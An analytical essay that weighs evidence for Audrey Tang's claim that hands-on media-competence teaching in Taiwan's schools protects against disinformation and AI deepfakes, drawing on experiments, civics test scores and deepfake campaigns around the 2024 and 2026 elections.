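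Huang, Jia and Yu (2024) combined 49 experiments on media literacy teaching, with 81,155 participants. Teaching reduced belief in misinformation by d = 0.27 and improved people's ability to tell true from false by d = 0.76. Courses with several sessions worked better than single lessons, so schools that teach the subject once a year will probably see less benefit. The effect on belief is almost the same size as the one Walter and colleagues found for finished fact-checks. This comparison is rough, but it shows no large gap like the one Tang describes. Training has a clear advantage in that people can apply it to claims no one has checked.

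Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested lighter forms of teaching in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Both fact-checks and media literacy tips reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. This matters a great deal where most of the news people see is true. Tang's emphasis on balance and on finding a second source might help, since it gives pupils a way to confirm a story as well as reject it, but this is a guess.

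None of these trials tests the most distinctive part of media competence, making journalism for other people. The nearest evidence is a meta-analysis by Jeong, Cho and Hwang (2012), which covered 51 studies of media literacy teaching on subjects such as smoking and violence. The average effect was d = 0.37, and it didn't vary with how involved the audience was. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned some pupils to report and publish and others to read critically, and then tested both groups on disinformation.

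No one appears to have run a trial of the 2019 curriculum in Taiwan. Because it was introduced in stages, researchers could reasonably have compared pupils who entered junior high school in 2018 with the otherwise similar pupils who entered a year later.

### Taiwan's civics scores

Tang relies instead on the International Civic and Citizenship Education Study (ICCS), which tests eighth-graders' civic knowledge. After mentioning the 2019 change from literacy to competency, Tang says that "by 2020" Taiwan's middle school students ranked among the top in the world. Taiwan's then premier, Chen Chien-jen, also cited the results as a success for the new curriculum, as TVBS News reported in *Taiwanese students excel in civic knowledge, OECD finds* (2023).

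There was no 2020 round, so the latest ranking available that year was from 2016, when Taiwan was already second in the world, behind Denmark. Taiwan took part in 2009, 2016 and 2022, with average scores of 559, 581 and 583. The 22-point rise came before the new curriculum reached schools, and the two-point rise since then is too small to mean anything.

The pupils in the 2022 round had also had little time to benefit from the new curriculum. An eighth-grader in the spring of 2022 had started junior high school in September 2020, after six years of primary school under the old curriculum. These pupils had spent less than two school years under the new one, and the pandemic interrupted part of that time.

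The curriculum may have helped Taiwan avoid a decline in civic knowledge between 2016 and 2022. The IEA, which runs the study, reported many decreases over that period and no increases. But most of the other countries with comparable results also avoided a decline. According to Education Week (2023), only six countries' scores fell.

In any case, the study is a poor test of Tang's argument because its main score is for knowledge of civic institutions and principles. 陳淑敏 (Chen Shu-min) and Liu Mei-hui note that the 2022 framework gave some attention to social media literacy, but a pupil can do well on the test without ever checking a rumour. Tang also says pupils feel they can shape the public agenda. Liu told the Taipei Times in 2022 that Taiwanese pupils were very engaged with civic matters on social media but took little substantive action, and spent far less time than average on activities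 outside school.

The International Computer and Information Literacy Study is a closer measure. Taiwan came fourth in computer and information literacy in the 2023 round, the Taipei Times reported. Taiwan hadn't taken part in earlier rounds, so it has no score from before the new curriculum for comparison.

Tang has also pointed to Taiwan's low social polarization. Most Taiwanese adults left school before 2019, so the curriculum can't explain much of that either.

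### Removing less

Tang's conclusion about censorship faces an objection from some European academics, which Tang recounts in the 2022 radio interview. They compared fact-checking to contact tracing, which works only while few people are infected. Once false information is everywhere and people don't know how to respond, they argued, a government has to remove it, much as it would impose a lockdown. Tang answers that a public with good habits can limit the spread of false information, and that the more people take part in checking, the less a country needs takedowns.

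Taiwan's experience is consistent with this answer but is weak evidence for it. The government had already chosen to avoid takedowns when Tang spoke to CPJ in 2019, before any school had formally adopted the new curriculum. It was relying on fast official replies and agreements with platforms. Tang said Facebook had promised to stop favouring posts that fact-checkers found false and to attach warnings to them. Foreign sponsorship of election advertising was also a crime. These other measures make it hard to tell how much difference trained citizens made, or would make on their own.

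Tang's better reason for keeping the state out of fact-checking is that a government that did the checking would hold too much power and could silence ideas it disliked, whereas independent checkers can also correct the government. This argument is about who should judge what is true, so it doesn't depend on whether checking a rumour protects the person who does it.

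## How Tang extends the argument to AI-generated content

Tang applied the media-making argument to deepfakes before most people had used generative AI. In the July 2022 radio interview, the host mentioned a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his troops to surrender, and worried that something similar could happen in Taiwan. Tang answered that once everyone has tried swapping faces themselves, nobody will be especially inclined to believe a face-swapped video.

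### Faces and typefaces

Tang gave the example of a deepfake video of Tang made by a young acquaintance. Tang lets anyone use images of Tang's face. Tang said an ordinary computer needed at most a day or two to produce a fairly convincing fake, and a more powerful one with a few extra days could have made it impossible to detect. In the video, the artificial Tang reminds viewers to check a message before passing it on.

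Tang compared AI-generated content with printing. When only professional typesetters could produce a printed page, black type on white paper looked like proof. Later, anyone could download the old foundries' typefaces and print something that looked like an old newspaper report. Once people knew this, Tang said, nobody believed a report just because of its typeface.

The argument has roughly four steps:

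1. A realistic face or a professional typeface is evidence only while it is hard to fake.
2. Cheap software makes it easy to fake, so it stops being evidence.
3. People go on trusting it until they learn how easy faking is, which they learn best by doing it.
4. They then have to judge a video by where it came from and who else confirms it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The typeface story doesn't support the third very well, because hardly anyone has forged a newspaper. People seem to have stopped trusting type because they knew others could forge it, so a teacher's demonstration might work as well as an exercise. The fourth step doesn't follow automatically either, because a pupil who has swapped faces knows that a video could be fake but hasn't learned how to find out whether it is. Tang fills this gap with a rule, "check first, don't forward", which schools would have to teach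 separately.

### Prebunking with pupils

In an undated remark on SayIt, Tang calls for "pre-bunking with the people, not just for the people". A government announcement warning about deepfakes is prebunking for the people. For Tang, prebunking with them means media competence, and Tang's example is again the pupils who correct presidential candidates during a debate. This is an odd example for deepfakes, because the pupils check whether a candidate's statement is true, and nobody watching a live debate doubts that the candidate made it. With a deepfake, viewers first have to work out whether the person made the statement at all.

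A lesson in face-swapping would fit Tang's reasoning better. It would also show the technique to pupils who might use it on classmates, though Tang pointed out in 2022 that a phone was already enough to do it.

Tang also wants pupils to use AI for their own purposes. In Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*, written after a visit in August 2025, Tang says generative AI should work "on the defending side". Tang wants children to be able to "navigate and steer AI" and come up with "their own deep research" and a balanced view. Several AI companies also use "deep research" as a name for tools that search the web and write a report, so it isn't clear how much of the research Tang expects the child to do.

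Tang described a personal example of this in SayIt's *2026-07-29 NHK Interview* (2026). When someone posts 4,000 words of abuse, Tang looks for the few words that could pass as constructive criticism and answers only those. This used to take "a lot of muscle", Tang says, but a language model now finds the passage quickly. Tang had practiced for years before giving that task to a model, and a twelve-year-old who starts with the model may never develop the skill.

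Tang sounded less confident two months later. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang says that AI tools improve month by month and "society's capacity to check can't keep up". Tang wants open checks that let people verify what AI is doing. Tang also advises deciding what to use AI for before choosing a tool, because a specialised tool is easier to check. Tang was talking about society as a whole, but the advice would also suit pupils, who could check an AI translation of a Ukrainian news page much more easily than an AI's answer about what is happening in Ukraine.

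### The election of January 2024

Deepfakes appeared before Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024, but they were few and often clumsy. In November 2023 a video seemed to show President Tsai Ing-wen advertising cryptocurrency investments. The Japan Times (2023) reported that her mouth was blurry, her voice was unfamiliar and she used a term common in China but rare in Taiwan. A month later, Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing* described three election deepfakes and noted that most false video and audio still consisted of "cheap fakes", which people make by relabelling real footage or editing it with ordinary tools. In one of the three deepfakes, someone had altered a video of Lai Ching-te, the ruling party's candidate, so that he seemed to praise an opposition alliance he had criticised, but his lips didn't match the words.

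More AI videos followed in the last month. Li, in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, describes one in which the American congressman Rob Wittman seemed to endorse Lai. Its maker had put a synthetic voice over a 2022 television interview about Ukraine. In another fake, Lai called himself "immoral Lai", which Taiwanese viewers could easily guess he would not do, but few of them knew how Wittman talks. A third video had an AI presenter allege that Lai had mistresses. The center found 101 fake accounts that had posted, shared or commented on it. Its staff also tried AI software freely available online and found that they could make a decent film in under 30 minutes.

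Other AI presenters read from a 300-page e-book of false claims about Tsai. According to GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan's Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave*, researchers didn't understand why anyone would send out a book as spam until they realised it was a script for the videos.

These campaigns seem to have achieved little. In *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests*, analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute judged that Chinese interference probably had a minimal impact, and gave most of the credit to Taiwan's civil society and some to the government. Schools can't have contributed much, since only the very youngest voters had been taught under the 2019 curriculum. Chen-Ling Hung, who directs National Taiwan University's graduate institute of journalism, told a Thomson Foundation webinar that warnings from the media and civic groups had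 put voters on their guard, GIJN reported. In Tang's terms, these warnings were mostly prebunking for the people.

### The campaigns of 2026

AI video reached many more people before the local elections of 28 November 2026. BBC Verify and The Reporter, a Taiwanese news site, found that a network linked to China had published more than 500 fake videos attacking the ruling party within a year, according to 洪聖斐's *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (2026). The videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, over half of them in the four months before the vote. The evidence for the link included posting times that matched office hours and posts from supposedly Taiwanese accounts in simplified characters, which Taiwan doesn't use. Meta removed nearly 2,700 accounts after Taiwan's government reported them, according to SETN's *數千萬觀看！AI深偽片狂攻賴清德、沈伯洋 BBC找到背後「真正兇手」* (2026).

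Some of the videos made false claims, for example that Lai, who was president by then, held an American green card. Others depicted Lai in a McDonald's uniform or Tsai doing a pop dance. Fact-checking does little against these because viewers can laugh at Lai without believing that he works at McDonald's. Tang ought to recognise this problem, having said in 2022 that a funny message can spread faster than disinformation.

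The most widely shared deepfake seemed to show Puma Shen, the ruling party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, taking drugs. Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) describes how FactLink, a Taiwanese fact-checking group, exposed the 23-second clip. Ma Li-hsin, who leads its investigations, first thought the man just didn't look much like Shen. Her team then found the original, a Chinese internet user's video with the same background and details, and a university expert confirmed that AI had generated part of the fake. The team also found that one of the accounts that spread the clip early on was based in China and another had previously posted a malicious deepfake.

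This case supports Tang's advice to check where a video comes from. The Shen, Wittman and Lai fakes all reused real footage, so checkers could find the originals. Tang has called reverse image search almost an instinct and the easiest tool for a beginner to learn, and a pupil could probably have traced at least one of these clips. But the method fails when there is no original. Another of the 500 videos showed Shen fighting an opposition candidate in a classroom. If AI generated the whole scene, a checker could only ask who posted it and whether any reporter had seen the fight.

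AI-written text can be even harder to check. Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, describes a post on a Chinese content farm that still contained part of an AI prompt, with instructions to rewrite an article in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but researchers found it in the editing history. Checkers can't count on mistakes like this. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) relays a New York Times story about Vanderbilt University research on AI-generated social media personas. These pose a similar problem because they deceive people about who is speaking.

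### Whether people can spot fakes

Experiments support Tang's view that people shouldn't rely on a video's appearance. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes. Participants were right about 55.5% of the time, which wasn't reliably better than guessing. Köbis and colleagues (2021) found that people also overestimated their ability, and that neither a warning about deepfakes nor a cash reward for accuracy improved their results.

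Training can help somewhat. Gray and colleagues (2025) spent about five minutes teaching people to notice faults in AI-generated faces, such as strange hair or the wrong number of teeth. People with ordinary face-recognition ability identified 51% of the fakes after training, against 31% without it. The improvement only brought them up to the level of guessing. Developers will also fix these faults, so a lesson about them will probably go out of date sooner than one about sources.

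Raising awareness can even do harm. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) told people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information didn't help participants identify the manipulated videos, and it made them more likely to think real ones were fake. None of these experiments asked people to swap faces themselves, so they don't test Tang's claim directly. But someone who has made a convincing deepfake in ten minutes might well become more suspicious of every video without getting better at telling real from fake.

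This matters because disinformation in Taiwan may aim to spread doubt rather than win votes for a particular candidate, according to experts who spoke to Chew (2026) for *Tackling doubt and distrust*. Jao warns of the "liar's dividend", in which people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake because fakes are now so common. Teaching pupils only to disbelieve what they see would therefore add to the doubt that campaigners may want. Tang's rule is better because a pupil who waits for a second source withholds judgment, though the pupil does have to look for that source.

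### Whether volunteers can keep up

Checking a fake can take much longer than making one. According to GIJN, one deepfake in the 2024 election took seven days to settle, while the FactCheck Center's staff needed half an hour to make a film. With luck, fact-checkers can be much faster. 陳慧敏 (Chen Hui-min, 2026), who founded FactLink, recalls in *事實查核工作如何面對AI時代的資訊操弄* that her colleagues debunked a misleading vote-counting video within 15 minutes on election night in 2020. She compares fact-checkers to ground troops who fight rumours one at a time. She says AI has increased the volume and speed of manipulation, and that checkers now need to identify the methods behind it and ask who benefits.

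A few organised groups could handle five hundred videos a year, which is between one and two a day. But Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million disputed or false items from China in the first nine months of 2026, or over 9,000 a day, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). The total was up about 48%. It isn't limited to AI-generated material and presumably includes many near-copies, which a chatbot like the one at Cofacts can answer with a single fact-check. Even so, a few very active volunteers write most of the replies at Cofacts, so schools would have to produce many more regular checkers to make much difference.

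Volunteers can use AI too. In 2025 X began a trial in which AI programs draft Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts, and human raters decide which notes appear. This is close to what Tang means by steering AI, though people in the trial judge fact-checks more than they make them.

In the Melbourne Asia Review, Tang looks beyond education and praises a 2024 anti-fraud law that fines platforms for leaving up fake advertisements, rules that let users take their data elsewhere, Community Notes, and "bridging systems" that promote common ground. Tang says the anti-fraud law has removed deepfake advertisements from Taiwanese Facebook and YouTube. Taiwan's separate law on election deepfakes has been much less useful. Since 2023, candidates have been able to ask the police to examine a suspected fake and, if the police confirm it, demand that platforms remove it within two days.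 In October 2026, Lin wrote in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* that nobody had reported an election deepfake this way in three years.

### Pupils who hand the work to AI

Taiwan's education ministry has encouraged AI in classrooms since October 2023, when it announced that primary and junior high schools should use generative AI as a teaching tool. It asked 300 classes to take part in a trial, the Taipei Times reported that year. By August 2026 the education minister was urging students to use AI responsibly and think independently, according to Focus Taiwan.

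The warning had some basis. A yam News report from the same month, about a training day for teachers, says that many pupils copy an AI's answer without reading it. The report gives no figures, and the training day's organiser promotes critical thinking in schools, so the report doesn't show how common this is.

Copying from AI is a particular problem for media competence. A pupil can now ask an AI to check a rumour, list the sources and write a balanced article about it. The finished work may meet every item on Tang's list even though the pupil has learned nothing. Tang could answer that the purpose was always the checking, because doing it protects people. But then teachers need to see how pupils did the checking. The New Taipei pupils who recorded their search terms and answered classmates' questions would be fairly easy to assess, at least if they did the work in class. A teacher could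 learn very little from an article handed in from home.

Some teachers make AI's mistakes the subject of the lesson. A Kinmen teacher surnamed Lin said at the training day that pupils in Lin's classes are taught to doubt AI, not banned from using it. Lin uses AI to generate a professional-looking article with hidden errors in its logic or figures, and groups of pupils investigate it by looking for original sources and comparing how reliable different sources are. 曾 reports in *拆穿AI假訊息!查核中心帶領人社營高中生變身資訊防禦魔法使* that FactLink's Ma, then at the Taiwan FactCheck Center, taught a similar workshop for high school pupils in July 2024. She showed them real examples of AI fakes and had them practise using reverse image search, Google Street View and AI-detection websites.

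Both lessons give pupils the hands-on checking that Tang recommends. Lin's also shows them that fluent writing can be wrong, much as face-swapping shows that a realistic face can be fake. Pupils still need to know something about the subject, or they won't notice that a figure looks odd. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan's looming AI literacy gap risks fueling misinformation* that Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, has warned that many people may lack the basic knowledge needed to judge AI output. Pupils who know that the teacher has planted errors may learn to find fault with everything, like the people in the deepfake experiments who came to doubt real videos. A teacher could guard against this by including some articles with no errors and giving credit to pupils who confirm that they are accurate.
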